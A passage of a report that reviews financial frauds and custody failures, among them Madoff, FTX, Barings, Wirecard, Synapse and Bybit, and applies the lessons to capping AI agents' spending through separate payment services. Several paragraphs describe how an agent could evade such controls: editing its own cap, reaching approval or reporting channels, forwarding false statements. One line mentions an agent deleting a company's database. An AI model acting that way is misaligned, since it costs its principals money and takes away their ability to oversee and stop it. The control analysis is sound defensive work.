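The SEC could have caught Madoff much earlier. Its inspector general found that it had enough information to investigate a possible Ponzi scheme in 1992, and that checking his trades with the Depository Trust Company (DTC) would have uncovered the fraud, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*. In 2006 Madoff gave SEC investigators his DTC account number. "Monday morning, they'll call DTC and this will be over," he recalled thinking, as quoted in the ABA Journal, but they never called. His clients could not have made the same check, because DTC deals with banks and brokers, not their customers.

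The custody rule of the time gave little protection to clients of a firm like Madoff's. Kaswell explains in *Congress and the SEC Should Enhance the Regulation of Investment Advisers* that in 2003 the SEC dropped the surprise examination requirement for advisers whose clients received quarterly statements directly from a qualified custodian. Madoff's firm was a registered broker, so once it had also registered as an adviser in 2006, it could act as its own qualified custodian and send the statements itself.

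The control report that the SEC introduced in 2009 would have made Madoff's fraud much harder, since the depository had no shares to match his firm's records. Kaswell wants the SEC to go further and ban affiliated custodians, because Madoff would have needed many more accomplices if a separate company had held the assets. The SEC had declined to impose a ban, partly because it would not suit some firms' business models.

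Kaswell's argument is stronger in Madoff's case. An accountant would have checked his records once a year, whereas an independent custodian would have kept the money out of his account from the start. This would have worked only if clients had sent their money directly to the custodian and the custodian had kept it. Some investment funds did appoint separate depositaries, but those depositaries left the assets with Madoff.

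### FTX and Alameda Research

Sam Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX, an exchange where customers bought and sold crypto assets, and Alameda Research, a firm that traded for its own profit. He founded Alameda in 2017 and FTX in 2019, and owned about 90% of Alameda. Customers chose their own trades, but Bankman-Fried and a few colleagues decided what happened to the deposits.

FTX was supposed to hold those deposits, but Alameda could reach them in two ways. First, FTX initially had no bank account for customers' dollars, so it told customers to wire money to accounts that Alameda controlled. FTX then credited the customers in its database, although Alameda held the cash.

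The second way was through the exchange's software. FTX lent to customers who wanted to make larger trades, and its software automatically sold a customer's holdings if they no longer covered the debt. In July 2019 FTX's programmers added a setting that let Alameda's balance fall below zero. The software also exempted Alameda from automatic sales, and FTX eventually gave it a credit line of $65 billion. These privileges let Alameda withdraw other customers' assets.

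A company that trades on an exchange to keep its markets active can have a legitimate reason to avoid automatic sales, since a software error could otherwise wipe it out. Bankman-Fried testified that he wanted to prevent such an accident. But preventing one did not require a $65 billion credit line, and FTX publicly said that Alameda followed the same rules as everyone else.

The first section recommended software-enforced limits for AI agents. FTX had such limits, and they worked on ordinary customers, but they failed to restrain Alameda because the people who profited from its trades could also change the code. A spending cap on an AI agent has the same weakness if the agent, or anyone who would benefit if it overspent, can edit the cap or add an exception.

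FTX also kept the records. An internal account tracked the dollars that customers had sent to Alameda's bank accounts, and by 2022 it showed a debt of about $8 billion. Customers saw only their own balances, which looked normal. John Ray, who took over as chief executive in the bankruptcy, told the court that the group had not reconciled its blockchain positions daily and had used an unsecured group email account to control access to private keys. FTX's former technology chief testified at the trial that the size of the customer protection fund shown on FTX's website came from a formula that included a random number.

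The arrangement lasted about three and a half years. In June 2022, when crypto prices fell and lenders demanded their money back, Alameda repaid them with FTX customers' deposits. On 2 November the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth was a token FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX stopped paying them on 8 November, and the group filed for bankruptcy three days later.

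A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. The judge found that customers had lost $8 billion, shareholders $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion, and sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

The bankruptcy plan promised most customers about 119% of their claims, so the defence argued that they had lost little. The judge compared this to a thief asking for a lighter sentence because he gambled with the stolen money and won. The payout was also less generous than 119% suggests, because the plan valued claims at November 2022 prices. Bitcoin cost less than $17,000 then, and more than $60,000 when the court approved the plan in October 2024.

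FTX's scheme would have been stopped early by a rule that required the company to keep customers' assets separate from its own and its affiliates', and an outside party to check the customer ledger against bank balances and blockchain holdings. The outcomes at two other businesses in the group support this. Japanese law required FTX's Japanese subsidiary to segregate customers' assets, and its customers could withdraw them again in February 2023. LedgerX, the group's U.S. derivatives exchange, had to segregate assets under futures rules and stayed out of the bankruptcy with its customers' property intact. Both were much smaller than the main exchange and had their own managers and regulators, so segregation may not explain the whole difference. But all three businesses had the same owner, and few other comparisons in this field hold the owner constant.

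### Barings

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, a London merchant bank. His official job was to buy futures contracts on Japanese shares on one exchange and sell matching contracts on another, earning a small profit from any difference in price. The two positions were meant to cancel out, so the bank believed it was taking little risk, but he was making large bets on the direction of the market.

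Leeson also managed the settlement office, which recorded the trades, paid the exchange and reconciled the accounts. Most of the bank's money was in London and Tokyo, so he did not hold all of it. But when he asked for cash for the deposits the exchange required, the bank sent it without matching the requests to actual customers' positions. The cash it had sent to Singapore rose from £221 million at the end of 1994 to £742 million by 24 February 1995. Barings' head office thus resembled the payment service in the first section that pays whatever an agent requests.

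Leeson hid the losing trades in account 88888, which he had opened in July 1992 to hold trading errors. He had a computer consultant change the software so that the account no longer appeared in most reports to London. When auditors asked about a gap of about £50 million in the 1994 accounts, he invented a customer debt and forged papers to support it.

The hidden loss was £2 million at the end of 1992, £23 million a year later and £208 million at the end of 1994. After an earthquake struck Kobe in January 1995 and Japanese shares fell, Leeson bought more futures, hoping prices would recover. The loss had reached £827 million by the time the bank failed. Three quarters of it came in the last eight weeks, so a yearly audit would have been too slow to prevent most of it.

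The scheme came out after 31 months, when a Barings official travelled to Singapore and began asking about the accounts. Leeson left the office on 23 February 1995 and did not return. Colleagues found account 88888 the next day, and the bank went into administration on 26 February. The Dutch group ING bought it for £1. A Singapore court sentenced Leeson to six and a half years in prison for deceiving the auditors and the exchange.

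Barings differs from the other two cases because Leeson wasn't stealing the money. The false profits raised his salary and bonus, but the missing £827 million went to the traders on the other side of his losing trades. Taking away his ability to send money to himself would not have prevented the loss. An AI agent that has no use for money could cause the same kind of loss if it made bad trades, kept the only record of them and reported that all was well.

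The custody rule for advisers would not have applied, since the money belonged to the bank. Segregation of duties would have worked, with a settlement office that did not answer to Leeson and a statement sent directly from the exchange to London. The Singapore exchange knew the size of the positions in account 88888 and wrote to Leeson's office about it in January 1995. The bank's internal auditors had warned in 1994 that he controlled both trading and settlement, and recommended separating the jobs. Management accepted the advice but didn't carry it out.

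### The ordinary form of the problem

Most cases are much smaller than these and involve no elaborate strategy. Besides the thefts described in the previous section, the SEC listed four other cases when it amended the custody rule in 2009:

- An adviser took 80% of its investors' money for personal use and for payments to other investors.
- A firm's co-founder and president took more than $23 million, with help from its chairman.
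- A firm and its majority owner took $685,000 from one client and $970,000 from another, and diverted about $493,000 that investors had paid into an offering.
- A firm took at least $2.3 million of client assets through its president, who was also its principal owner.

Some of the six cases were still allegations when the SEC listed them. In five of the six, including the two from the previous section, the SEC pointed to an owner, founder or president. Such a person can overrule a colleague who is supposed to check withdrawals, and often hired that colleague.

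Larger samples show the same pattern. *Essays on Financial Institutions and Advisors* (Farizo, 2020) examines fraud cases that Farizo, Stephen Dimmock and William Gerken collected from SEC actions against investment managers between 2001 and 2016. Of 639 cases at registered advisers, senior executives committed or knowingly accepted 529, or 83%. Employees who evaded their firm's controls committed the other 110. The median loss was $3.2 million when executives were involved and $1.3 million when they were not.

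*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, found a similar gap across all industries, with a median loss of $475,000 in frauds by owners and executives and $50,000 in frauds by ordinary employees. Rules that split duties among a firm's own staff are therefore weakest where the losses are largest. An outside custodian is harder for an owner to overrule.

### How much of the fraud needed access to the assets?

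An outside custodian can prevent only frauds that depend on getting hold of client assets. Farizo's data allow a rough estimate of how common these are.

| Type of fraud at registered advisers, 2001–2016 | Cases | Investor losses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct theft | 212 | $5.2 billion |
| Misrepresentation, such as lying about past returns | 161 | $2.8 billion |
| Self-dealing, such as trading with clients at unfair prices | 145 | $0.9 billion |
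| Overstating assets to charge higher fees | 49 | $1.0 billion |
| Ponzi schemes | 37 | $27.5 billion |
| Late trading in mutual funds | 35 | $1.7 billion |

Direct theft and Ponzi schemes, the two types that most clearly need access to the money, made up 39% of the cases but 84% of the losses. Even without Madoff's scheme, which dominates the total, the two types account for about 70% of the losses. The loss figures are incomplete because the researchers could not find an amount for 143 of the 639 cases.

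An outside custodian would have done little about most of the other 61% of cases. It might have exposed some of the advisers who overstated assets, because the custodian's statements would have shown different amounts.

### Do advisers with custody commit more fraud?

The available data do not show that advisers with custody of client assets commit more fraud, as we would expect if custody made fraud easier. Farizo and two co-authors compared detected frauds with filings of Form ADV, the disclosure form that registered advisers file at least once a year. On their first form, 17.9% of the firms that later committed a detected fraud reported custody, compared with 18.2% of the other firms.

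The researchers then used 128,468 yearly observations to estimate each firm's risk of fraud, accounting for its size, age, past violations, conflicts of interest and type of client. The coefficient for custody was −0.07, with a standard error of 0.04, which was not statistically significant. For a typical firm with a 1% chance of fraud in a given year, an effect of that size would lower the chance to about 0.8%.

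Farizo offers two explanations. Advisers with custody face stricter audits, which may cancel out the extra temptation. Alternatively, custody may help dishonest advisers hide their frauds, so fewer frauds appear in the data. Farizo favours the first explanation because an earlier study covering 2001 to 2006 found no relation between custody and fraud, and the SEC tightened the audit requirements afterwards.

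Another result in the thesis gives the first explanation a little more support. If custody helped advisers hide fraud, frauds at firms with custody should tend to last longer. The estimated effect of custody on whether an existing fraud continued into the next year was almost exactly zero. But the estimate is imprecise, and it covers only frauds that somebody eventually discovered.

The form's custody question is also too broad to settle the matter, because it groups advisers who can merely withdraw money from an independent bank with firms like Madoff's that hold all the assets themselves.

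Simply comparing firms that use outside custodians with firms that don't would probably overstate the benefit of separation. An honest adviser loses little by using an outside custodian and may choose one to reassure clients, while an adviser who plans to steal has good reason to avoid one. The comparison would therefore credit custodians for the honesty of advisers who were already honest. Clients create a similar bias. According to Kaswell, nearly all hedge fund managers now use unaffiliated custodians, partly because institutional investors insisted on it. Such investors also check their managers in other ways, and Farizo found less fraud at firms with larger average accounts.

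Other disclosures were more informative than custody. The earlier study, *Predicting fraud by investment managers* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2012), found that past violations, conflicts of interest and weak monitoring helped to predict fraud. An investor who avoided the riskiest 5% of firms would have avoided 29% of the fraud cases and more than 40% of the losses. In Farizo's longer sample, the same approach caught 341 of the yearly fraud observations, or 27%. It also flagged 6,360 observations of firms with no detected fraud, about 19 false alarms for each fraud observation caught. A regulator can use such a model to decide where to look first, but it can't replace keeping the money out of the adviser's control.

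### Evidence from changes in the rules

A change in the law avoids part of the selection problem because it forces firms to adopt a control whether or not they want it. The 2009 custody amendments could have provided such a test, but they came just after the financial crisis and Madoff's arrest, when clients and regulators had also become more suspicious. GAO's *Investment Advisers* (2013), a report to Congress on the amended rule, covered its requirements and costs but not its effect on theft.

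Farizo's comparison with the earlier study is weak evidence that the amendments helped, because many frauds from the later years may still be undiscovered. The median fraud in the sample lasted three years, and some lasted more than a decade.

Hedge funds provide a cleaner test of outside oversight in general. The SEC adopted a rule in 2004 that made many of their advisers register, and a federal court overturned it in 2006. According to Farizo's summary of their 2016 work, Dimmock and Gerken found that hedge funds misreported their returns less after the requirement began and more after it ended. Colleen Honigsberg independently reached the same result in 2019. The advisers did not choose when the rule would start or stop, so their honesty is unlikely to explain the change. But registration imposed several duties at once, and the studies measured misreported returns rather than stolen assets.

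### What the survey of workplace fraud adds

ACFE's survey covers a much wider range of organisations. ACFE members reported on 2,402 frauds they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, across 143 countries and territories. The median fraud cost $104,000 and lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Tips exposed 43% of cases, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. More than half the frauds occurred because the organisation lacked internal controls or somebody overrode existing ones.

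Organisations that used surprise audits had median losses 50% lower than those that did not, and they detected frauds in half the time. Management review was associated with losses 55% lower, and continuous monitoring of data with losses 53% lower. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* gives a reduction of 49% for job rotation and compulsory holidays. Both put someone else in charge of the records for a while, which would have put Leeson at risk of being caught.

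These percentages do not show how much each control reduces losses. In the same list, organisations with a formal code of conduct also had median losses 50% lower, the same figure as for surprise audits, yet a written code does not physically stop anyone from stealing or involve counting any money. A more plausible explanation than the code itself is that well-run organisations tend to have codes of conduct along with many other controls, and that the combination, or simply better management, keeps losses down.

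The survey also includes only organisations that discovered a fraud. Readers can use it to compare the size and length of those frauds, but not to count the thefts a control prevented. This could make a good preventive control look useless. If an outside custodian stopped every small theft and missed only a few large ones, those of its users that appeared in the survey would have unusually high losses.

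In the survey, frauds by three or more people had a median loss of $324,000, against $55,000 for someone acting alone. Splitting duties forces a thief to find accomplices, but these figures don't show that it increases losses from fraud. The survey cannot include people who gave up because they found no one to help them, and those who did find help may have attempted larger thefts because they had to share the money.

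## How did assets go missing when a separate custodian existed?

Some of Madoff's victims lost their money even though they had an outside custodian. They had bought units in European funds whose depositary banks were supposed to hold the assets.

A separate custodian can pass the assets back to the decider (LuxAlpha) or keep accurate records that never reach the auditor (Peregrine). The account it supposedly runs may not exist (Wirecard), or may have the right balance when nobody can tell whose money it is (Synapse). The custodian's staff may also approve a transfer they have misunderstood (Bybit). At Infinity Q, the manager made his money by lying about what the assets were worth, so he did not need to take them.

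### LuxAlpha's custodian handed the assets to Madoff

LuxAlpha was a Luxembourg fund open to the general public. UBS's Luxembourg bank set it up in February 2004 with Access, a group that raised money for Madoff from wealthy Europeans. The prospectus named the bank as custodian and, until 2006, as manager. It did not mention Madoff or his firm.

LuxAlpha's *Summons Before the District Court of and in Luxembourg* (2009) describes a different structure. The fund's liquidators brought this claim against UBS, the auditor Ernst & Young and others after the fund collapsed. On the day LuxAlpha was created, UBS signed an agreement that made Madoff's firm its sub-custodian, meaning a company that holds assets on a custodian's behalf. Six weeks later, UBS also gave the firm authority to trade. Madoff's firm could then choose the investments, hold them and report on them, just as it did for its direct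 clients.

The liquidators point to fees as a motive. Madoff charged commissions on trades but no management fee, so the firms that brought him clients could keep the usual 2% of assets and 20% of profits. In return, they had to open an account with him, transfer the assets into it and let him manage them. A custodian that insisted on holding the securities itself would probably have lost the business.

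In August 2006 LuxAlpha put itself under a newer law that barred one company from being both manager and custodian. UBS moved the manager's job to a sister company. According to the liquidators, Madoff's firm went on doing both jobs, so the fund complied only on paper.

UBS had no independent records to compare with Madoff's. His firm sent it tickets for trades that never happened, and UBS forwarded the details to a sister company, which used them to calculate the price at which investors bought and sold their fund units. On 17 November 2008, the LuxAlpha fund reported assets of $1.41 billion. It had placed about 95% of its money with Madoff and had about €38.8 million left the following April, according to Business Standard.

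The summons is one side's account, but Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, also criticised the bank. In *The Madoff case* (February 2009), it called UBS's poor due diligence "a serious breach of the supervisory duty of a depositary bank". It said that a depositary must know at all times how a third party has invested the assets and where they are, and that delegating their safekeeping does not reduce this responsibility. The CSSF gave UBS three months to prove that it had the staff and procedures to do the job.

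That November the CSSF ordered HSBC's Luxembourg arm, the depositary of another fund caught up in the fraud, to show it could independently reconcile securities held with sub-custodians. The regulator also said nobody involved had told it how many functions Madoff's firm performed. The Madoff Trustee's *Second Amended Complaint* alleges that UBS deliberately concealed Madoff's role from the CSSF.

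Investors have found it hard to recover money from the depositary. One French management company bought LuxAlpha shares for a fund in 2006 and asked for its money back on 12 December 2008, the day after Madoff's arrest. It sued the depositary and lost. In July 2014 Luxembourg's Court of Appeal held that the fall in the value of the shares was LuxAlpha's own loss and that shareholders had no direct claim against the depositary (Arendt & Medernach, *Madoff fraud*, 2014).

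In the United States, Irving Picard, the trustee recovering money for Madoff's customers, sued UBS, Access and LuxAlpha itself in 2010. According to Picard's *Trustee's Thirty-Fifth Interim Report* (2026), the parties were still gathering evidence more than 15 years later. In June 2026 he dropped his claims against the Access companies, which admitted no liability. The *Stipulation and Order for Dismissal* (US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, 2026) leaves his claims against the other defendants in place.

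### How the EU responded

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012) identified a gap in the EU's rules for retail funds. The rules barred one company from both managing a fund and acting as its depositary, but did not explicitly extend this separation to the companies to which the manager and depositary delegated their work. Both could therefore delegate to Madoff. Member states also disagreed about who should pay when a sub-custodian lost assets. In some countries the depositary had to reimburse investors, while in others it was liable only if it had chosen the sub-custodian carelessly.

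The EU adopted a reform on 23 July 2014, eight days after the LuxAlpha appeal ruling. Mondaq's *UCITS V Directive* summarises the central proposal, which made a depositary generally liable for securities that its sub-custodian lost, even if it had chosen that firm carefully. The detailed rules also treat a security as lost if the fund was thought to own it but never did, as happened to Madoff's clients. Outside auditors must regularly check that a sub-custodian has the securities. Investors can now claim directly against the depositary, provided that nobody is compensated twice.

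Under these rules UBS would probably have had to replace what Madoff's firm claimed to hold. A potential $1.4 billion bill might have led it to refuse the business, but liability works only through that incentive, and only if the bank can pay. In the reform, only the outside audit would have produced new information, though its value depends on who does it, as the case of Madoff's own auditor shows.

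A company could make UBS's mistake with an AI agent if its payment service, to save work, gave the agent the service's own bank login. The company would still have a custodian on paper, but the agent could move the money itself.

### Peregrine's owner answered the auditors' letters

Peregrine Financial Group was a futures broker in Cedar Falls, Iowa. The law required it to keep customers' money apart from its own, and it had an account for that purpose at US Bank, which had no stake in Peregrine. The owner, Russell Wasendorf Sr., stole from customers and hid the thefts with forged bank statements. InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges* reports that he wrote in a signed confession that the forgeries had begun nearly 20 years earlier. He made them with Photoshop, Excel, scanners and ordinary printers.

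Peregrine reported that it held about $380 million for customers on Friday 6 July 2012, just over half of it at US Bank. The following Monday, Wasendorf attempted suicide. Regulators told Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and put the manager on the phone, and the manager said the account held about $5 million. Roth (2012), president of the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, described the call in Senate testimony.

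US Bank could have given the same answer years earlier. An auditor normally confirms a balance by posting a form to the bank, where an officer signs it and sends it back. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of futures markets, found that Peregrine's auditor let the company's own accounting staff prepare the form and choose the address. According to the CFTC (2013), the fraud then worked as follows:

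1. Peregrine's staff gave the auditor a completed form and an addressed envelope.
2. The auditor posted the form to what looked like the bank's post office box, which Wasendorf secretly controlled.
3. Wasendorf collected the form, confirmed the false balance and forged a bank employee's signature.
4. The auditor received what appeared to be independent proof from the bank.

During its 2010 and 2011 audits, the NFA mailed its own requests to the same box, using an address from a letter that purported to come from the bank. Both of Peregrine's outside checkers therefore relied on an address that Wasendorf had supplied, so he could deceive them in the same way.

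The forgeries worked until the NFA switched from paper to electronic statements, according to farmdoc daily's *Peregrine Financial Group Two Years and Counting* (2014). The switch exposed Wasendorf because the bank's answer no longer passed through his post office box. The electronic format alone would not have been enough, since he had also learned to forge online bank statements. A company that checks an AI agent's spending should get statements directly from the bank, since a file the agent downloads and forwards proves little.

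Better confirmation would have revealed the thefts but not prevented them. The CFTC found that Wasendorf alone controlled the customer account and the reports about it, and that the auditor had missed this weakness. A second person who could block withdrawals might have stopped him. In June 2013 the CFTC also sued US Bank, alleging that it had unlawfully used and held the customers' money.

Wasendorf pleaded guilty and received a 50-year prison sentence in January 2013, with an order to pay more than $215 million in restitution. The auditor worked alone and lacked the expertise to audit a futures broker, and the CFTC permanently barred the auditor from practising before it. The National Futures Association (2013) accepted the 21 recommendations from an outside review of its audits, which included training in professional scepticism.

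### Wirecard's trust accounts had no money in them

Wirecard was a German payments company worth more than €24 billion at its peak. It said that partner companies in Asia processed card payments on its behalf, and that €1.9 billion from this business was held in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines. The trust accounts let management explain why the money did not appear in the company's own bank accounts, although having a separate trustee hold the cash would normally make the figure more believable.

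In June 2020 the auditor EY could not find the money. The two banks, BDO and BPI, denied any relationship with Wirecard, and the Philippine central bank said the money had never entered the country's financial system, according to BOL News (2022). Wirecard then admitted that the cash probably did not exist, Chanjaroen reported on 22 June in *That missing $2.1 billion in Wirecard's accounts?* (2020). Wirecard filed for insolvency that week, owing creditors nearly €4 billion, according to DW's *Wirecard fraud trial begins in Germany*.

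EY had approved the accounts for 2017 and 2018 without qualification. At the insolvency administrator's request, a court annulled both sets on 5 May 2022. According to Wirecard's *Munich I Regional Court upholds action for annulment in full* (2022), a statement issued on the administrator's behalf, the court saw strong grounds to believe that the trust assets had never existed, or at least not to any significant extent. The judgment by Munich Regional Court I (2022) mentions an account at the Singapore bank OCBC into which Senjo, one of the partner companies, paid a total of 49,378.30 Singapore dollars (roughly €32,000) between September 2016 and April 2020.

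Annulling the accounts also helped the administrator recover money. Wirecard had paid dividends out of profits it never made, and those payments lost their legal basis when the accounts became void. Wirecard's *Contestation of dividends* reports that in June 2023 a higher court considered the former chief executive's appeal against the ruling evidently futile.

The Munich court has also held former board members liable for €140 million. Baker McKenzie's *Wirecard board members liable for EUR 140 million* (2025) explains that one of their mistakes was a €100 million unsecured loan for a business in Asia, granted even though a KPMG special audit had cast doubt on whether the business existed. Even full payment would cover only a small part of creditors' losses.

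Wirecard's fraud resembles Peregrine's, except that Peregrine had a genuine bank account with too little in it. In both cases the bank could expose the lie once a checker contacted it. A trustee makes that harder, because the account is in the trustee's name and the bank may refuse to discuss it with anyone else. A checker who relies on the trustee's word therefore needs to know who chose the trustee. Wirecard chose its own, although its figures were the ones that needed checking.

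The checker could also ask the trustee to move a large sum, such as €500 million, into an account that the checker chooses, because nobody can forge its arrival. But a successful transfer proves only that the trustee can obtain that amount. Madoff met his clients' withdrawals for years with other people's deposits. The test is most convincing when it covers the whole balance at once.

### Synapse's ledger did not match the banks' balances

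Synapse was a company that connected financial apps such as Yotta and Juno to banks. The banks held the users' money, while Synapse kept the ledger that recorded how much belonged to each user. When Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, many users lost access to their savings.

Much of the money was in pooled accounts, which bankers call "for benefit of" or FBO accounts. Suppose a bank holds $10 million in one for 5,000 users. The bank knows the total, but only the middleman's ledger shows each user's balance. If those balances add up to $12 million, each one can look normal to the user while $2 million is missing. The bank can't tell whose money is missing, or whether the error is in the ledger or in its own account.

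Synapse's users had the same problem on a larger scale. In June 2024 the court-appointed trustee, Jelena McWilliams, reported that users had balances of $265 million but the banks held only $180 million for them, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Synapse bankruptcy trustee says $85 million of customer savings is missing*. She later estimated the potential shortfall at $65 million to $96 million. She wrote to federal regulators that many users could not pay for food and basic living expenses, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report*.

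In July 2024 the Synapse bankruptcy trustee (2024) knew of no reported shortfall in users' demand deposit accounts, which were held at the same banks as the pooled accounts but were simpler. Both types relied on the same middleman, so pooling is a likely part of the explanation for the shortfall in the pooled accounts, although the two types may also have served different apps and users.

The banks needed months to work out whom to pay. Evolve Bank & Trust's *Update on Ledger Reconciliation and Release of End User Funds* (2024) says that the bank hired a consulting firm and finished its reconciliation on 18 October. By 12 November the banks had returned more than $187 million, according to the Synapse bankruptcy trustee. This was 85% of the $219 million they had reportedly held in May, not 85% of what users believed they had. The trustee's June report had given a lower figure for the banks'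 holdings, $180 million.

McWilliams never established the exact size or source of the shortfall, but she concluded it existed before the bankruptcy. She lacked the money to investigate further and asked the court to convert the case to a liquidation or dismiss it, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*. Deposit insurance did not help because it pays out when a bank fails, and these banks had not failed.

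American Banker's *CFPB to hold Synapse responsible for missing customer funds* describes a plan to compensate users with penalties collected in other cases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would obtain a judgment against Synapse with a nominal penalty, which would let it pay users from the fund that holds those penalties. The fund had $118.9 million available in September 2024.

The banks had custody of the money but no list of its owners that they could trust. Nobody has established that Synapse stole the missing money. If each bank had kept its own copy of the ledger and compared it with the pooled balance daily, staff would have found a gap of even a few thousand dollars within a day, while they could still trace the payments behind it.

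### Bybit's staff approved the theft

Bybit is a crypto exchange based in Dubai that holds its customers' assets. On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about 400,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether, worth nearly $1.5 billion, from the exchange. SecurityWeek's *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge* reports that the FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor.

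The attackers diverted the assets to an unidentified address during a transaction, according to Al-Monitor's *North Korea behind $1.5 billion crypto theft, FBI says* (2025). CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* explains that they exploited a free software product that Bybit used to move its ether, probably in combination with phishing. The transfer needed approval from several people at Bybit, who all gave it. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that their screens showed the correct address, but that the message they signed changed the wallet's rules and gave the hackers control of it.

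Requiring several approvals did not stop this attack because all the approvers relied on the same compromised software. The two-person rule in the SEC's October 2026 proposal would not have stopped it by itself either. Each approver would also have needed a separate device that decoded the transaction and showed what it would do.

An approver who relies on an AI agent's own summary of a payment has the same weakness. They may read the summary carefully and still authorise something other than what it describes, so the description should come from the system that will execute the payment.

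If the wallet had capped the size of each transfer, under rules that the approvers could not change in a single step, it would have limited the loss even if the deception worked. Detecting the theft afterwards did little to reverse it. CSIS estimates that the thieves laundered at least $160 million within 48 hours. Bybit said it replaced the missing ether within days through loans and purchases, so its customers did not bear the loss, but a smaller custodian might have gone bankrupt.

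### Infinity Q lied about what the assets were worth

Infinity Q Capital Management ran a mutual fund and a hedge fund that invested heavily in complex derivatives. These were private contracts with banks and had no public market price. The founder and chief investment officer, James Velissaris, told investors that an independent pricing service valued some of the holdings. The SEC (2022) alleged that he inflated the value of the two funds' assets by more than $1 billion between February 2017 and February 2021.

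The pricing service was a separate company, but Velissaris could alter the inputs to its models and, according to the SEC's announcement of the charges, also manipulated their code. The valuations investors received therefore reflected his own choices, even though they came from an outside firm's software. He collected more than $26 million in profit distributions. Price and Johnson reported for Reuters that the SEC's concerns about the valuations forced Infinity Q to liquidate its mutual fund in 2021. Velissaris pleaded guilty to securities fraud in November 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in April 2023.

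A custodian can confirm that a fund owns a contract, but it usually has no duty to value it. False values can badly harm investors even if no assets are moved. Suppose a fund has a million units and assets worth $60 million, but the manager values them at $100 million. An investor who sells 100,000 units receives $10 million instead of $6 million. The other investors are left with $50 million, or about $55.56 a unit instead of $60. Anyone who buys at the false price pays $100 for a unit worth much less, and the manager charges fees on $40 million that does not exist.

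Infinity Q had a valuation committee that could have objected. The SEC charged one member, Scott Lindell, with failing to respond properly to several red flags and obtained a final judgment against him (SEC, 2024). Lindell worked for the firm that Velissaris had founded, so he was in a weak position to overrule Velissaris.

A better check would have used information that Velissaris could not edit. The banks on the other side of the contracts had their own copies of the terms and estimates of the value, and an outside valuer could have requested both directly. The estimates would not have matched exactly, because models differ, but a $1 billion gap would have been hard to explain.

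The table below matches each failure with the control most likely to have exposed or stopped it.

| What failed | Case | Control that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The custodian delegated safekeeping to the firm that chose the investments. | LuxAlpha | A ban on combining the two jobs that also covers sub-custodians, with outside proof that the securities exist |
| The auditors' letters to the bank went to the owner. | Peregrine | Confirmation directly from the bank, through a contact that the auditor found independently |
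| The money in the trust accounts did not exist. | Wirecard | Confirmation directly from the banks, and a test transfer of the whole balance |
| Nobody could reliably match the pooled money to its owners. | Synapse | A separate copy of the users' ledger at each bank, compared with the balance every day |
| The approvers saw a false description of the transaction. | Bybit | A separate device that shows each approver what the transaction will do, and a cap enforced by the wallet |
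| The manager falsified the value of the assets. | Infinity Q | A valuation based on terms and models that the manager cannot change |

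## What conditions must hold for separation to bind an AI agent?

Separation binds an AI agent if the company can state the most that the agent could cost it, and that figure holds even when the agent makes the worst choices open to it. Suppose the payment service caps the supply-ordering agent at $5,000 a day. It sends the company a statement every week, and the company needs one day to cut off the agent's access. In the worst case, the agent starts wasting money just after a statement and spends up to the cap every day until the company stops it:

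$5,000 × (7 days until the next statement + 1 day to revoke access) = $40,000

This bound does not depend on the agent's intentions or competence, which are hard to measure. It does depend on six conditions:

- Every payment passes through the payment service's check, with no other route to the money (complete mediation).
- The agent cannot change its mandate, including the cap.
- The agent cannot reach the channels that carry approvals and reports.
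- The custodian sees the real effect of each instruction, whatever the agent says about it.
- The principal receives independent statements, and someone reconciles them with other records.
- The principal can revoke the agent's access quickly.

The $5,000 daily limit no longer holds if the agent can reach the money another way or raise its own cap. If the statements are false or nobody reads them, nobody knows when to stop the agent, and the loss can grow until the account is empty.

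### How the loss bound changes

The $40,000 bound is approximate. If the cap resets at midnight, an agent that starts late in the evening can use nine daily allowances in eight days and spend $45,000. Delays matter more, since the bound rises to $65,000 if the statement takes three days to arrive and accounts staff take another two to read it. Daily statements with no such delays would lower the bound to $10,000 without blocking any legitimate orders, so a company should usually try faster reporting before a tighter cap.

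The calculation also assumes that the first statement reveals the waste. If each statement has a 50% chance of revealing it, the company needs two statements on average, and the average loss is $75,000. The account balance is then the only certain limit on the loss.

Twenty agents with separate caps of $5,000 a day can lose $800,000 in the same eight days. If they share one $5,000 daily cap, the maximum loss returns to $40,000, but a single faulty agent can use up the day's allowance and leave the other nineteen unable to order anything. A company can combine the two, for example by keeping the individual caps and adding a shared cap of $20,000 a day, which limits the loss to $160,000.

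US brokers face a similar problem with customers who trade by computer. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The limits must cover each customer's total and the broker's own. Brokers can still set these limits badly. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, lists unreasonable limits on daily totals among the faults it has found at firms.

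The bound covers only money that leaves through the payment service. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did its damage without buying anything.

### A limit on the wrong part of the route

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 even though the account where its troubles appeared had a $2 million limit. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the loss in a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

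Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In late July a technician updated the program on seven of its eight servers but missed the last one, which still contained code Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August that server kept sending new orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short.

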